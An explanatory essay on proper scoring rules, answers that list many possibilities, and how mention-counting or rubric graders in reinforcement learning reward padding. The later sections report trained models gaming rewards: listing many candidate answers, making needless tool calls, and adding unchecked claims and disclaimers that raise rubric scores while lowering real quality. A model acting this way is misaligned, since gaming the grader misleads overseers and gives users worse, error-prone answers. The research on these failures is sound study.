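# Proper scoring rules and answers that list many possibilities

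## Two ways to answer when unsure

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Meteorologists and statisticians developed such rules to judge forecasts like "70% chance of rain". Researchers now also use them to train language models to give a confidence level with their answers.

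An unsure answerer can take the easier option of naming several possibilities so that the right one is somewhere in the text. Whether this improves the score depends on the grader.

### One question, four replies

Suppose a question has exactly one right answer and five candidates for it, A to E. The answerer, who may be a person or a model, leans towards A without being sure of it. The answerer's probabilities are 0.50 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.15 for C, 0.10 for D and 0.05 for E. Here are four possible replies:

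- the single answer: "A"
- the short list: "A or B or C"
- the full list: "A, B, C, D or E"
- the list with probabilities: "A 0.50, B 0.20, C 0.15, D 0.10, E 0.05"

All four answers are based on the same beliefs. The short list and the full list are disjunctive answers, which name several rival possibilities without indicating how likely each one is.

Which reply earns the most depends on how the grader uses the gold answer, which is the answer treated as correct. An exact-match grader gives a point if the reply is the gold answer and nothing else. A mention-counting grader gives a point if the gold answer appears in the reply, whatever else the reply contains. A third kind of grader applies a scoring rule to the probability that the reply assigned to the gold answer.

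| Reply | Exact match | Mention-counting | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | A point if A is right | A point if A is right | No number to score |
| Short list | Never a point | A point if A, B or C is right | No numbers to score |
| Full list | Never a point | Always a point | No numbers to score |
| List with probabilities | Never a point | Always a point | A score that depends on the probability of the right answer |

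The single answer is the best reply to an exact-match grader. With a mention-counting grader, no reply scores higher than the full list. Only the list with probabilities includes the numbers a scoring rule needs. The last two rows are identical in the mention-counting column because adding probabilities to the list doesn't change its score there.

There is a good case for preferring the list with probabilities, because a reader can recover the other three replies from it but cannot recover the probabilities from any of them. The top entry gives the single answer, and dropping the two least likely candidates gives the short list. The single answer doesn't show that A is no more likely to be right than wrong. The full list is certain to contain the truth, but for a reader who already knew the five candidates, its informativeness (how much an answer narrows down the possibilities that were open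 before) is zero.

In practice, graders often compromise. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,000 short factual questions and the instructions for grading it. A reply can mention several candidates and still earn credit if it eventually commits to the correct one. A reply that only lists possible guesses is graded "not attempted", so neither of the bare lists would earn credit. The list with probabilities would presumably count as committing to A, and the grade would be the same whether the answerer gave A a probability of 0.50 or 0.95.

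### How a reward shapes a model

The choice of grader matters more when the grades are used to train the model. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and samples from them, so it can give different replies to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by scoring the replies and adjusting the model so that those with high scores become more probable. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

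*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) states the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected value of R(y, y*), where y is the reply the policy samples for a prompt, y* is the gold answer and R is the reward function. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the reply matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise. Puri and colleagues point out that this gives an unsure model a reason to guess.

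Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the process on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The policy generated 16 replies to each prompt, and a second language model scored them. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then adjusted the policy's weights to make replies that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. The updated policy generated new replies for the next step, and training ran for 300 steps.

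Matching against a gold answer works for arithmetic. It works badly for a question like one in Gunjal and colleagues' medical set, which asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A good reply has to get several things right. For such questions researchers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. The bicarbonate rubric has seven items:

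- applying the dosing formula (5 points)
- recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours (5)
- explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first (4)
- showing the steps of the calculation (3)
- using the patient's own data (3)
- interpreting the base deficit (2)
- failing to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection (minus 1)

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) turn the checklist into a reward by adding up the weights of the good items a reply satisfies and the bad items it avoids, then dividing by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. A reply that applies the dosing formula, recommends the right dose and explains that a full correction would be risky, but does nothing else on the list, gets 5 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 15 of 23 possible points, for a reward of about 0.65.

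People could not keep up with checking 16 replies to every prompt against each criterion, so researchers use a grading model, also called a judge or verifier. This is a language model that receives the prompt, the reply and the criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version, it returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. They instruct it to count a criterion with several parts as met only if the reply satisfies all of them.

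Some rubric items are stricter than others about what else a reply says. The bicarbonate rubric requires a clear recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, and a reply of "100, 150 or 200" would arguably fail it. But many items only require that a reply include something. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write their rubrics, and the instructions gave "mentions that CT does not require contrast" as a sample criterion. The same instructions told the model to begin each penalty item with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The penalty in the bicarbonate rubric is of the first kind, so a reply avoids it by mentioning one more thing.

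Developers increasingly build rubric-like criteria into the training of the models they release, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), which cites technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs of this.

The training loop contains replies and numbers, but nothing that refers to what the researchers hoped to get. The numbers are a measurable proxy for quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how optimisation can make a model more likely to produce outputs that maximise the proxy at the expense of the real objective. In reward hacking, the measured reward goes up without the achievement it was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues write that in rubric-based training, the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training-time grader applies it, which can differ from meeting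 the rubric's purpose. Shan and Shao describe replies that satisfy the wording of a criterion but miss its meaning.

The running example shows how this could happen with lists. Suppose that 12 of the 16 sampled replies give the single answer "A", the other four give the short list, and the right answer is B. A mention-counting grader rewards the four lists and none of the single answers, so the update makes lists more likely. On another question, where A is right, all 16 replies earn the same reward, so the update doesn't change how likely lists are. Over thousands of such questions, the updates only ever make lists more likely, so the policy drifts towards them without any plan to deceive.

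### Three things called hedging

People who complain that a model hedges may have quite different habits in mind, and graders do not treat them alike.

One way to answer when unsure is to list competing answers. Puri and colleagues describe a doctor who suspects that a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen has acute appendicitis or a right-sided kidney stone. *SimpleQA Verified* includes a factual question about which famous drummer opened a Wahoo's Fish Taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. The gold answer is Travis Barker, but an unsure model could reply "Travis Barker, Tommy Lee or Lars Ulrich".

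Lists of this kind can be useful. The doctor with two suspicions can use her short list to choose tests, such as a blood count and a urine test. Radiologists, who interpret medical scans for other doctors, are familiar with lists that have no natural end. *Radiology reporting* (Brady, 2018) quotes a spoof article about a "master radiologist" who raises every known disorder as a possible cause of what a scan shows. The referring doctor can do nothing with such a report, even though it can hardly be wrong.

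A second habit is to give one answer and say how confident one is in it. Brady repeats the suggestion that a radiologist who wants to spare a patient further scans can write that a finding is "almost certainly present". Haas and colleagues give their grading model an example of a correct reply to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children: most people would say Malia and Sasha, but the speaker is not sure and would have to double-check. The original version of that test, from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), also includes an instruction to mark a false statement incorrect even with "I think" in front of it. Because expressing doubt doesn't change the grade, a model trained on such grades would have no reason to use "I'm not sure" accurately.

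Accuracy in this sense is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a well-calibrated answerer calls many things 70% likely, about 70% of them turn out to be true. Calibrated answers can still be uninformative. If every question in a long series has five candidates and one is right, someone who always gives each candidate a probability of 0.20 is perfectly calibrated but tells the reader nothing about which one is right.

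The other way is to make the claim itself less specific. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* discusses the phrase "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level". The last four words limit the claim to blood clots in the larger arteries of the lungs, so the smaller branches could still contain clots, even though the phrase sounds like an all-clear. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses the example of the aviator Amelia Earhart's birth date, July 24, 1897. A model that has high confidence in the month and year but not the day can answer "July 1897", which is slightly less detailed but more likely to be right.

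Goren and colleagues also suggest judging how informative a claim is by how much it narrows the set of things that fit it. "Born in London" rules out most people, while a vaguer phrase would rule out fewer. By this standard, a vague claim is less informative even when every word is true. McCoubrie (2026) likewise complains in *The rules of actionable reporting* that vague radiology reports, though not necessarily inaccurate, leave the referring doctor unsure what to do.

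Logically, a vague answer differs little from a list, since "July 1897" amounts to a list of 31 dates. But a mention-counting grader can score them differently, because only the written-out list contains the string "July 24, 1897". An answerer who honestly gives the month could therefore score lower than one who lists every date in it.

The list with probabilities from the running example combines two of these habits, because it names alternative answers and attaches a confidence to each. Puri and colleagues give a medical example in the same form, in which a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to tuberculosis and 0.30 each to pneumonia and bronchitis. This reply can be checked against the illness the patient turns out to have, and a proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting the probabilities it actually believes.

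McCoubrie distinguishes hedging from the proper expression of uncertainty by motive, quoting a definition of hedging as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". This distinction makes sense for a head of department reviewing a colleague's reports. It is of little use in training, where the grader has only the text of the reply and a model can produce evasive text with no motive at all. The difference has to come from how the reward treats the text, which raises the question of how to reward honest uncertainty without also rewarding lists.

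## What "A or B or C" actually claims

A common complaint about replies like "A or B or C" is that they can hardly be wrong and therefore tell the reader hardly anything. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A disjunction, meaning a statement of the form "A or B or C", is true if at least one of its parts is true.
2. Adding a part therefore never lowers the statement's probability, and usually raises it.
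3. The more probable a statement is, the less it rules out.
4. So a list rules out less as it grows, and a long enough list rules out almost nothing.

Steps 1 and 2 are elementary logic. A longer list is true whenever the shorter one is, and also when only the new part is true. This has little to do with what makes a good answer. *Guessing as Compression* gives the example of someone who sees a small bird. "A sparrow or an ostrich" is at least as probable as "a sparrow", but it would be an absurd guess.

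In the running example exactly one candidate is right, so the probability that a list contains the answer is the sum of its candidates' probabilities. The reply "A" has a 0.50 chance of being false. "A or B or C" is false only if the answer is D or E, which has a probability of 0.15. "A, B, C or D" is equivalent to "not E", and the full list has no chance of being false.

### Why a safer claim has less content

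The best-known defence of step 3 comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) defined a statement's empirical content as the class of its potential falsifiers, the possible observations that would contradict it. One of his examples compares the law that all heavenly bodies move in circles with the law that they all move in ellipses. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so any orbit that refutes the ellipse law also refutes the circle law, while an elongated elliptical orbit refutes only the circle law. The circle law therefore has more content and is less probable. Popper treats it as a general rule that what he calls a statement's logical probability rises as its falsifiability falls. Tautologies, which are true whatever happens, have no potential falsifiers and so no empirical content.

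Lists of candidates work the same way. Suppose a reader already knows that the answer is A, B, C, D or E. B, C, D or E would refute "A", but only D or E would refute "A or B or C". For that reader, the full list of five is effectively a tautology.

*Logic and Information* describes an early theory by Carnap and Bar-Hillel, from the 1950s, which treats information as a set of excluded possibilities. The usual measure of how much information a claim carries is the logarithm of one over its prior probability, or its probability before the reader heard the answer. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a claim that halves the possibilities carries one bit. If the reader thought all five candidates equally likely, "A" had a prior probability of 1/5 and carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, while "A or B or C" had a prior probability of 3/5 and carries log₂ (5/3) ≈ 0.74 bits.

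| Reply | Chance of being false, for the answerer | Bits, for a reader who thought all five equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2.32 |
| A or B | 0.30 | 1.32 |
| A or B or C | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| A, B, C or D | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| A, B, C, D or E | 0 | 0 |

Popper was wary of such numbers. He compared two statements only when the potential falsifiers of one include all those of the other, as with circles and ellipses. "A" and "B or C" are not comparable by that test, because outcome B would refute only "A" and outcome A would refute only "B or C". He thought any scale that ranks all statements must contain something arbitrary that doesn't come from logic. In the table, the arbitrary part is the reader's assumption that the five candidates are equally likely. A different assumption would change the bits, which matters a good deal for the argument.

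Content alone can't measure how good an answer is, because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. For a reader who shares the answerer's probabilities, "A" carries 1 bit and "E" carries 4.32, so an answerer scored on content alone would always name the least likely candidate. On Popper's scale, a self-contradiction is the most falsifiable kind of statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the statements he thought interesting to science have high content and low probability but come close to the truth.

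### Three ways to read a list

So far "A or B or C" has meant that the answer is one of the three. On this disjunctive reading, the claim is false if the answer is D. People who write such lists often mean something weaker.

A list can also be a set of claims that the answer might be A, that it might be B, and that it might be C. In the standard logic of possibility, something is possible if its opposite is not necessary. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, use this definition in a method for rewriting a model's answers as vaguer claims that are more likely to be true. If "possible" means "compatible with what the speaker knows", then "it might be A" is true as long as the speaker's information leaves A open. The claim was still true if the answer turns out to be D, so no single outcome can refute it. It could be false, for example if the speaker had already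 ruled A out, but showing that would take evidence about the speaker.

Padding the list with D weakens the claim if the list is read as a disjunction, but strengthens it if the list is read as a set of "might be" claims, because the speaker is then committed to one more thing. That added commitment is about the speaker's own state of knowledge, so a grader who has only the gold answer can't check it.

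A reader who needs to act on the list "A or B or C" turns it into rough probabilities, and might give each of the three 1/3 and give D and E zero. The answerer's probabilities were 0.50 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.15 for C, with 0.15 left over for D and E, so this reader underrates A, overrates B and C, and wrongly dismisses D and E. Another reader might take the order of the names as a ranking and give A the largest probability, and the list doesn't settle which reader is right.

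A single sentence can be read in all of these ways. Suppose somebody is asked which drummer opened the Wahoo's Fish Taco restaurant and replies, "It could have been Travis Barker, Tommy Lee or Lars Ulrich." If the answer is Barker, the speaker can treat the list as a ranking and point out that his name came first. If it is Ulrich, the speaker can say that he was on the list, which is all that a disjunction requires. If it is Ringo Starr, the speaker can say that "could" only meant the three names were possible.

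Each of these defences is fair on one reading of the sentence, but the speaker chooses the reading after learning the answer, and only this makes the sentence unfalsifiable. A speaker who commits in advance to the disjunction will be wrong if the drummer is a fourth person. Committing to "might be" is safe whatever the answer, but the speaker then can't claim to have named the right man when it turns out to be Barker.

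Numbers would remove most, but perhaps not all, of this freedom. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model's "80% chance" may describe the model's confidence rather than how often such answers are correct.

### When a list is informative

Even when read as a disjunction, "A or B or C" can still be informative, although it is a safer answer than A alone. Suppose one of a company's 10,000 employees leaked a document, and the directors suspect them all equally. An investigator names three people and reports that one of them did it. Her answer carries log₂(10,000/3) = 11.7 bits, nearly as much information as the 13.3 bits a single name would have carried.

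If the candidates are equally likely, an answer that lists three names gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58, fewer bits of information than an answer that gives one, whether there are five candidates or 10,000. That loss is most of the 2.32 bits available with five candidates, but a small part of the 13.29 available with 10,000. The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how informative it is unless one knows how many candidates there were.

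The investigator example also shows a gap in the argument. Suppose she is 99% sure that the culprit is one of her three. Her claim is then worth about 0.01 bits by her own probabilities, but the directors gave it a probability of only 0.0003. Step 3 is correct for any one set of probabilities, but the complaint about lists tends to mix two. It uses the speaker's probabilities to show that the list is safe, then concludes that the reader learns nothing. How much the reader learns depends on the reader's probabilities. People pay experts largely for claims that the expert is confident in and the listener would have thought unlikely.

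The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful the missing information would be. If a car won't start and a mechanic says the fault is in one of three parts inside a sealed unit, which garages only replace whole, learning which part it is would supply the missing 1.58 bits but wouldn't change the repair or the bill. The list is therefore a complete answer for the owner's purposes.

In the opposite case, a list excludes very little, but what it excludes matters. "A, B, C or D" carries only 0.32 bits for a reader who thought A through E equally likely. If E is the only one of the five illnesses that could kill the patient overnight, this list, though it looks evasive, lets the doctor send the patient home.

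An "A or B or C" claim is therefore empty when the reader was already almost sure that the answer was on the list and the few possibilities it removes would not have affected the reader's decisions. If the reader was completely certain, the list removes nothing, so the second condition holds automatically. A set of "might be" claims doesn't exclude any outcome, so it is empty at any length unless the reader had never thought of one of the options or learns something from the fact that the speaker still considers them open.

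A milder complaint survives all this: even an informative list leaves out how likely its writer thinks each option is.

### What people want from an uncertain answer

Listeners seem to value informativeness as well as truth, so the safest answer is not always the best one. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested this with estimates of quantities, where a wide interval is comparable to a long list. In three studies, participants ranked estimates in order of preference, and their rankings fitted a model that adds together accuracy and informativeness.

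*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports responses to a question about the number of United Nations member countries in 1987. Respondents saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. Although only the wide interval contains 159, 90% of respondents judged the narrow one better.

Their measure of accuracy divides the distance from the truth to the middle of the interval by the interval's width, rather than simply marking the interval right or wrong. The middle of "140–150" is 14 from the truth and the width is 10, so the error is 1.4. The middle of "50–300" is 16 from the truth and the width is 250, so the error is about 0.06. The wide interval is far more accurate on this measure, so the model can only explain people's dislike of it by its lack of information. A simpler explanation is also possible for this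 item, because the middle of the narrow interval was slightly closer to the truth and someone who ignored the widths would have made the same choice.

The model also penalizes false precision. "120–140" and "130–132" miss the true figure by almost the same distance, but their errors are about 1.5 and 14 because the second range is much narrower. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990), an early conference paper, describes a test of such choices in a practical setting. Respondents imagined that they were senators who had asked two aides for quick estimates and later looked up the truth. For federal spending on education in 1987, one aide had said $20 to 40 billion and the other $18 to 20 billion, when the actual figure was $22.5 billion. Respondents said which aide they would prefer to consult in future, and the model predicted their preferences.

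The 1997 paper moved from how people judge estimates to how they make them. In one study, 44 University of Chicago students answered 42 general-knowledge questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. For each question they could choose among several scales, ranging, for example, from centuries to single years. Only 55% of their intervals contained the right answer, or 46% excluding the coarsest scale, which covered the whole range and so always contained it.

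A second group of 43 people were explicitly asked to give intervals they were 95% sure of. Their intervals contained the truth 43% of the time and were not significantly wider than the first group's. The typical respondent would have needed intervals 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

Yaniv and Foster think these results suggest that people balance accuracy against informativeness when they choose an interval. Overconfidence is the obvious rival explanation, and it is somewhat plausible for the second group, since the instructions asked for near-certainty and nobody in the group achieved it. A contributor to the discussion of *The case for overconfidence is overstated* suggests that people have a largely unconscious habit of trading accuracy for informativeness, and that they keep doing it during experiments. Hit rates alone aren't enough to distinguish such a habit from overconfidence.

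Research on memory supports the idea that the trade-off is at least partly deliberate. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people recalling facts adjust how coarse their answers are to serve both goals. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) looks at people who know too little to give an answer that is both confident and useful. They could answer as coarsely as they liked, but often answered more precisely than their confidence justified. They could avoid this when "don't know" was an option.

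Yaniv and Foster also point out that a listener notices a uselessly vague forecast immediately but may not find out for months whether a precise one was wrong, so human forecasters have a reason to lean towards precision. A grader with a gold answer, however, detects errors at once, and a vague answer loses no points unless the grading rules include a penalty for vagueness.

### Good guesses

A numerical estimate such as 150 can be nearly right, but a list of drummers that omits the right one is just wrong. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) deals with questions of the second kind. Its main example is Latif, who has offers from four law schools. Past applicants with the same offers chose Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and New York University (NYU) 12%.

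If someone asks where Latif will go, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both sensible guesses. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, even though it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%). "Not Yale" is also strange, despite being much more probable than "Yale". So people don't choose the most probable statement, and they don't seem to accept every statement above some probability threshold either.

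Dorst and Mandelkern draw several rules from such cases, some from earlier work by the philosopher Ben Holguín. A guess may name any number of candidates, but if it includes one, it must also include every more probable candidate, a rule they call filtering. This gives some support to readers who treat a list as a rough set of probabilities. If the person who says "A or B or C" follows the rule, each of the three is at least as likely as D or E, so together they have a probability of at least 0.60. The rule does not specify how this probability is divided among them.

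Whether a guess is good also depends on the question. "Yale" is a good guess about where Latif will go, but "no", with a probability of 62%, is the better guess about whether he will go to Yale. Dorst and Mandelkern accept this. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) treats it as troubling, because a rational person's guesses ought to be coherent with one another.

To explain the rules, Dorst and Mandelkern assign each guess an expected value:

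expected value = P × J^Q

P is the probability that the guess is true. Q is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out, so with five possible answers, "A" has a Q of 4/5 and "A or B or C" has a Q of 2/5. J is at least 1 and measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. A false guess is worth nothing, however specific it is.

Q differs from the logarithm in the table above, which would make "NYU" a more informative reply than "Yale" simply because it is less expected. Dorst and Mandelkern object that both replies answer the question completely. They add that a guess often teaches the listener nothing. If everyone knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, hearing somebody guess "heads" changes nobody's probabilities, yet it is still a better guess than "tails". The bits measure how much a reader would learn by accepting the answer as true.

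In the running example with J set to 2, the single answer "A" is worth 0.50 × 2^0.8 = 0.87. "A or B" is worth 1.06, "A or B or C" 1.12, "A, B, C or D" 1.09 and the full list exactly 1, so "A or B or C" is the best guess. The best guess is "A or B" when J is between about 2.6 and 5.4, and "A" alone when J is higher. Guessers who give these different answers have the same beliefs but differ in how much they value a specific answer, so none of them is making a mistake.

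Dorst and Mandelkern base their theory largely on their own sense of which guesses sound reasonable, and they do not offer it as a prediction of what particular people will say. It also conflicts with the United Nations result, because it requires any true guess to be worth more than any false one, while nine out of ten of Yaniv and Foster's respondents preferred an interval that missed the truth. The conflict probably comes from near misses, which Dorst and Mandelkern deliberately set aside. In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper keeps the trade-off but argues that their formula violates plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes a different formula. Linnemann and Azhar have since developed another account in *Better permissible guesses* (2024).

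The formula is still useful for describing graders. Mention-counting amounts to setting J to 1, so the expected value is the probability of being right, and the best guess is the full list.

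## Why counting mentions pays for longer lists

With a mention-counting grader, the expected reward for a list is the probability that the gold answer is on it. Each new name adds its own probability of being right, so adding a name never lowers the expected reward. In the running example, "A" has an expected reward of 0.50, "A or B or C" has 0.85, and the full list has 1.00.

Anyone who lists all five candidates gets the full reward of 1.00. An expert who gives A a probability of 0.50 scores no higher than a beginner who thinks all five are equally likely, although the expert would be right far more often if each could give only one answer. Training on this reward therefore does little to teach a model which candidates are more likely.

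Counting mentions also gives the model no incentive to report the probabilities it already assigns. The full list earns 1.00 whether it comes with honest probabilities, the same numbers in reverse order, or no numbers. Since the numbers make the reply longer without raising its score, even a slight preference for shorter replies would remove them.

Listing more names raises the score most when the answerer is least sure. Going from one name to five adds 0.50 in the running example, but only 0.05 for someone who is 95% sure of A. Long lists are therefore likely to appear mainly on hard questions, where a reader would most like to know the probabilities.

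### Charging for wrong names

An obvious remedy is to take points off for wrong names. Let w be the credit for naming the right answer, v the penalty for each wrong name, and d the probability that the grader catches a wrong name. If an option has probability p of being right, naming it changes the expected reward by

w × p − v × d × (1 − p)

This is positive when

p > vd / (w + vd)

Suppose the penalty equals the credit and the grader catches one wrong name in ten, so w = v = 1 and d = 0.1. The break-even probability is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The best reply is "A, B, C or D", because D's probability of 10% is just above break-even and E's 5% is below it.

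| Reply | Expected reward, d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| A or B | 0.700 | 0.570 | 0.050 |
| A or B or C | 0.850 | 0.635 | −0.225 |
| A, B, C or D | 0.950 | 0.645 | −0.575 |
| A, B, C, D or E | 1.000 | 0.600 | −1.000 |

If the grader catches half of all wrong names, the break-even probability rises to 33% and the best reply becomes just "A". A designer who can't raise d above 0.1 could get the same reply by making the penalty more than 2.5 times the credit, which raises the break-even probability above B's 20%.

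Penalties do shorten lists, and a designer who knows d can choose where the lists end. But the best reply is still a bare list of every option above the cut-off, which doesn't show that A is five times as likely as D. If no option reaches the cut-off, the best reply is to list nothing, even when the answerer has narrowed a thousand candidates down to five. Adding honest probabilities doesn't change the score in any of these cases.

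The value of d depends on the grading criteria as well as on how careful the grader is. An answer loses points for a wrong name only if a criterion covers the mistake and the grader notices it. If the criteria cover one mistake in ten, d can't exceed 0.1 even with a perfect grader.

### Models that learned to list

Several research groups have run into this incentive, mostly while working on something else. In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions with a search tool, and compared three rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model. One reward was recall, the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the reply. When rewarded for recall, the model learned to write much longer answers with a lot of irrelevant information, and a judge model rated them well below the answers it gave when trained with the other rewards.

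Wu and colleagues also tried subtracting a length penalty from the recall score:

0.2 × log₂(reply length / (8 × gold answer length)), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.8

This formula doesn't penalize length until the reply is eight times as long as the gold answer. If length is measured in words, a gold answer of "Travis Barker" allows 16 words without penalty, enough for the full names of eight drummers. A reply of any length earns at least 0.2 if it contains the whole gold answer. The penalty made the answers much shorter, but Wu and colleagues observed that the model could still exploit the reward by listing many possible answers within the limit.

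They settled on having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct give a reward of 1 if the reply was consistent with the gold answer and 0 otherwise. This beat the recall reward by 34.71 points and the length-penalised version by 19.48. The same model apparently judged that comparison, which would favour the policy trained on its rewards.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern in *ZEROSEARCH*, from preliminary experiments with another search-trained model. The model tended to write very long answers, which raised the chance of including the correct one. They call the reward "exact match", but a strict exact-match grader would give such answers no credit, so their version presumably credited any reply that contained the gold answer. They replaced it with an F1 score, which also penalizes surplus words.

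Lists can also grow when the items aren't mutually exclusive. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition model that produced long strings of emotion words. The metric ignored synonyms, so they didn't lower the score, and each additional word was another chance to match the gold answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model wrote critiques, and the reward measured how much of a human critique they covered. The model wrote far too many, and its benchmark performance fell while its training reward rose.

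The clearest measurements come from chemistry. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by calling software tools, such as one that looks up a compound's molecular weight. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average. When the reward depended only on the share of the needed calls that the model made, it made 18.33 calls per question. These covered 98% of the needed calls, but four out of five calls were unnecessary, and in 97% of cases the model used up its budget without answering the question. About half of the calls were repeats, which didn't affect the reward. Adding a precision term to the reward reduced the average to about 3.1 calls.

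A tool call is not an answer, though, and several emotion words can be true of one person, so only the two search experiments involve answers close to "A or B or C". Their evidence is a sentence or two of observation, without counts. Still, the behaviour is what the arithmetic predicts, and in every case it caused enough trouble that the researchers changed the reward.

### Rubrics and the pull towards completeness

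A rubric item that requires a reply to list three symptoms, or to state a particular fact, in effect counts mentions. The policy doesn't receive the rubric as input during training, so it can't use the rubric to choose which facts to include. A sentence with probability p of satisfying an item of weight w adds pw to the expected score. Unless some penalty applies, every further sentence that might satisfy an item therefore raises the expected score.

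Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such rewards affect a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they did one run with a weak grading model (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the replies again for comparison, but its grades were not used in training.

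Mistakes by the grading model caused some of the problems. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the rubric items that had newly started to earn credit the whole panel rejected. In the medical run, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In about a fifth of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases across all four runs, the grader had accepted a reply for being on the right topic when the item required a specific claim.

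Other problems remained when the grading was good. For the medical run with the strong grader, the panel compared replies from the trained model and the untrained one. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

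| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average reply had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The judges without the rubric had instructions to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter reply with none. This probably widened the gap, though it is also a sensible way to judge medical advice.

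To explain the split, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward a reply for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the grader to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither class. During training, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the "contains something" items and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the others. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, are easy to add to a medical answer, and their rate rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

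Among replies to the same prompt from different stages of training, those that satisfied more of the "contains something" items tended to make more factual claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were wrong barely changed (−0.01). This fits padding with a low d. The trained model made more claims, some of them were wrong, and little in the rubric took points off for those.

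The study shows a model adding claims for completeness, which is not quite the same as listing rival answers. Its counts don't distinguish claims that can all be right, such as three symptoms of one disease, from rival answers such as A to E, of which at most one can be right. Mahmoud and colleagues also acknowledge that their account of the cause is correlational. Rubric satisfaction, length and errors moved together, but the team didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to test whether the decline would go away. They also trained each configuration only once.

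### Better graders and more penalties

Better graders and more negative criteria can reduce these faults but not eliminate them. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, replacing the weak grader with the strong one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even a perfect grader has to give credit for mentioning X when the rubric item is "mentions X", and it can't deduct points for an error that no item covers.

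It is harder to say whether more negative criteria would close the gap. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has the most relevant experiments, which use HealthBench, a medical test with detailed criteria for each question and a smaller set of consensus criteria written by physicians. The consensus criteria cover whether the reply gets the important decision right for the patient, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. After the model Qwen3-4B was trained on ordinary medical rubrics, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

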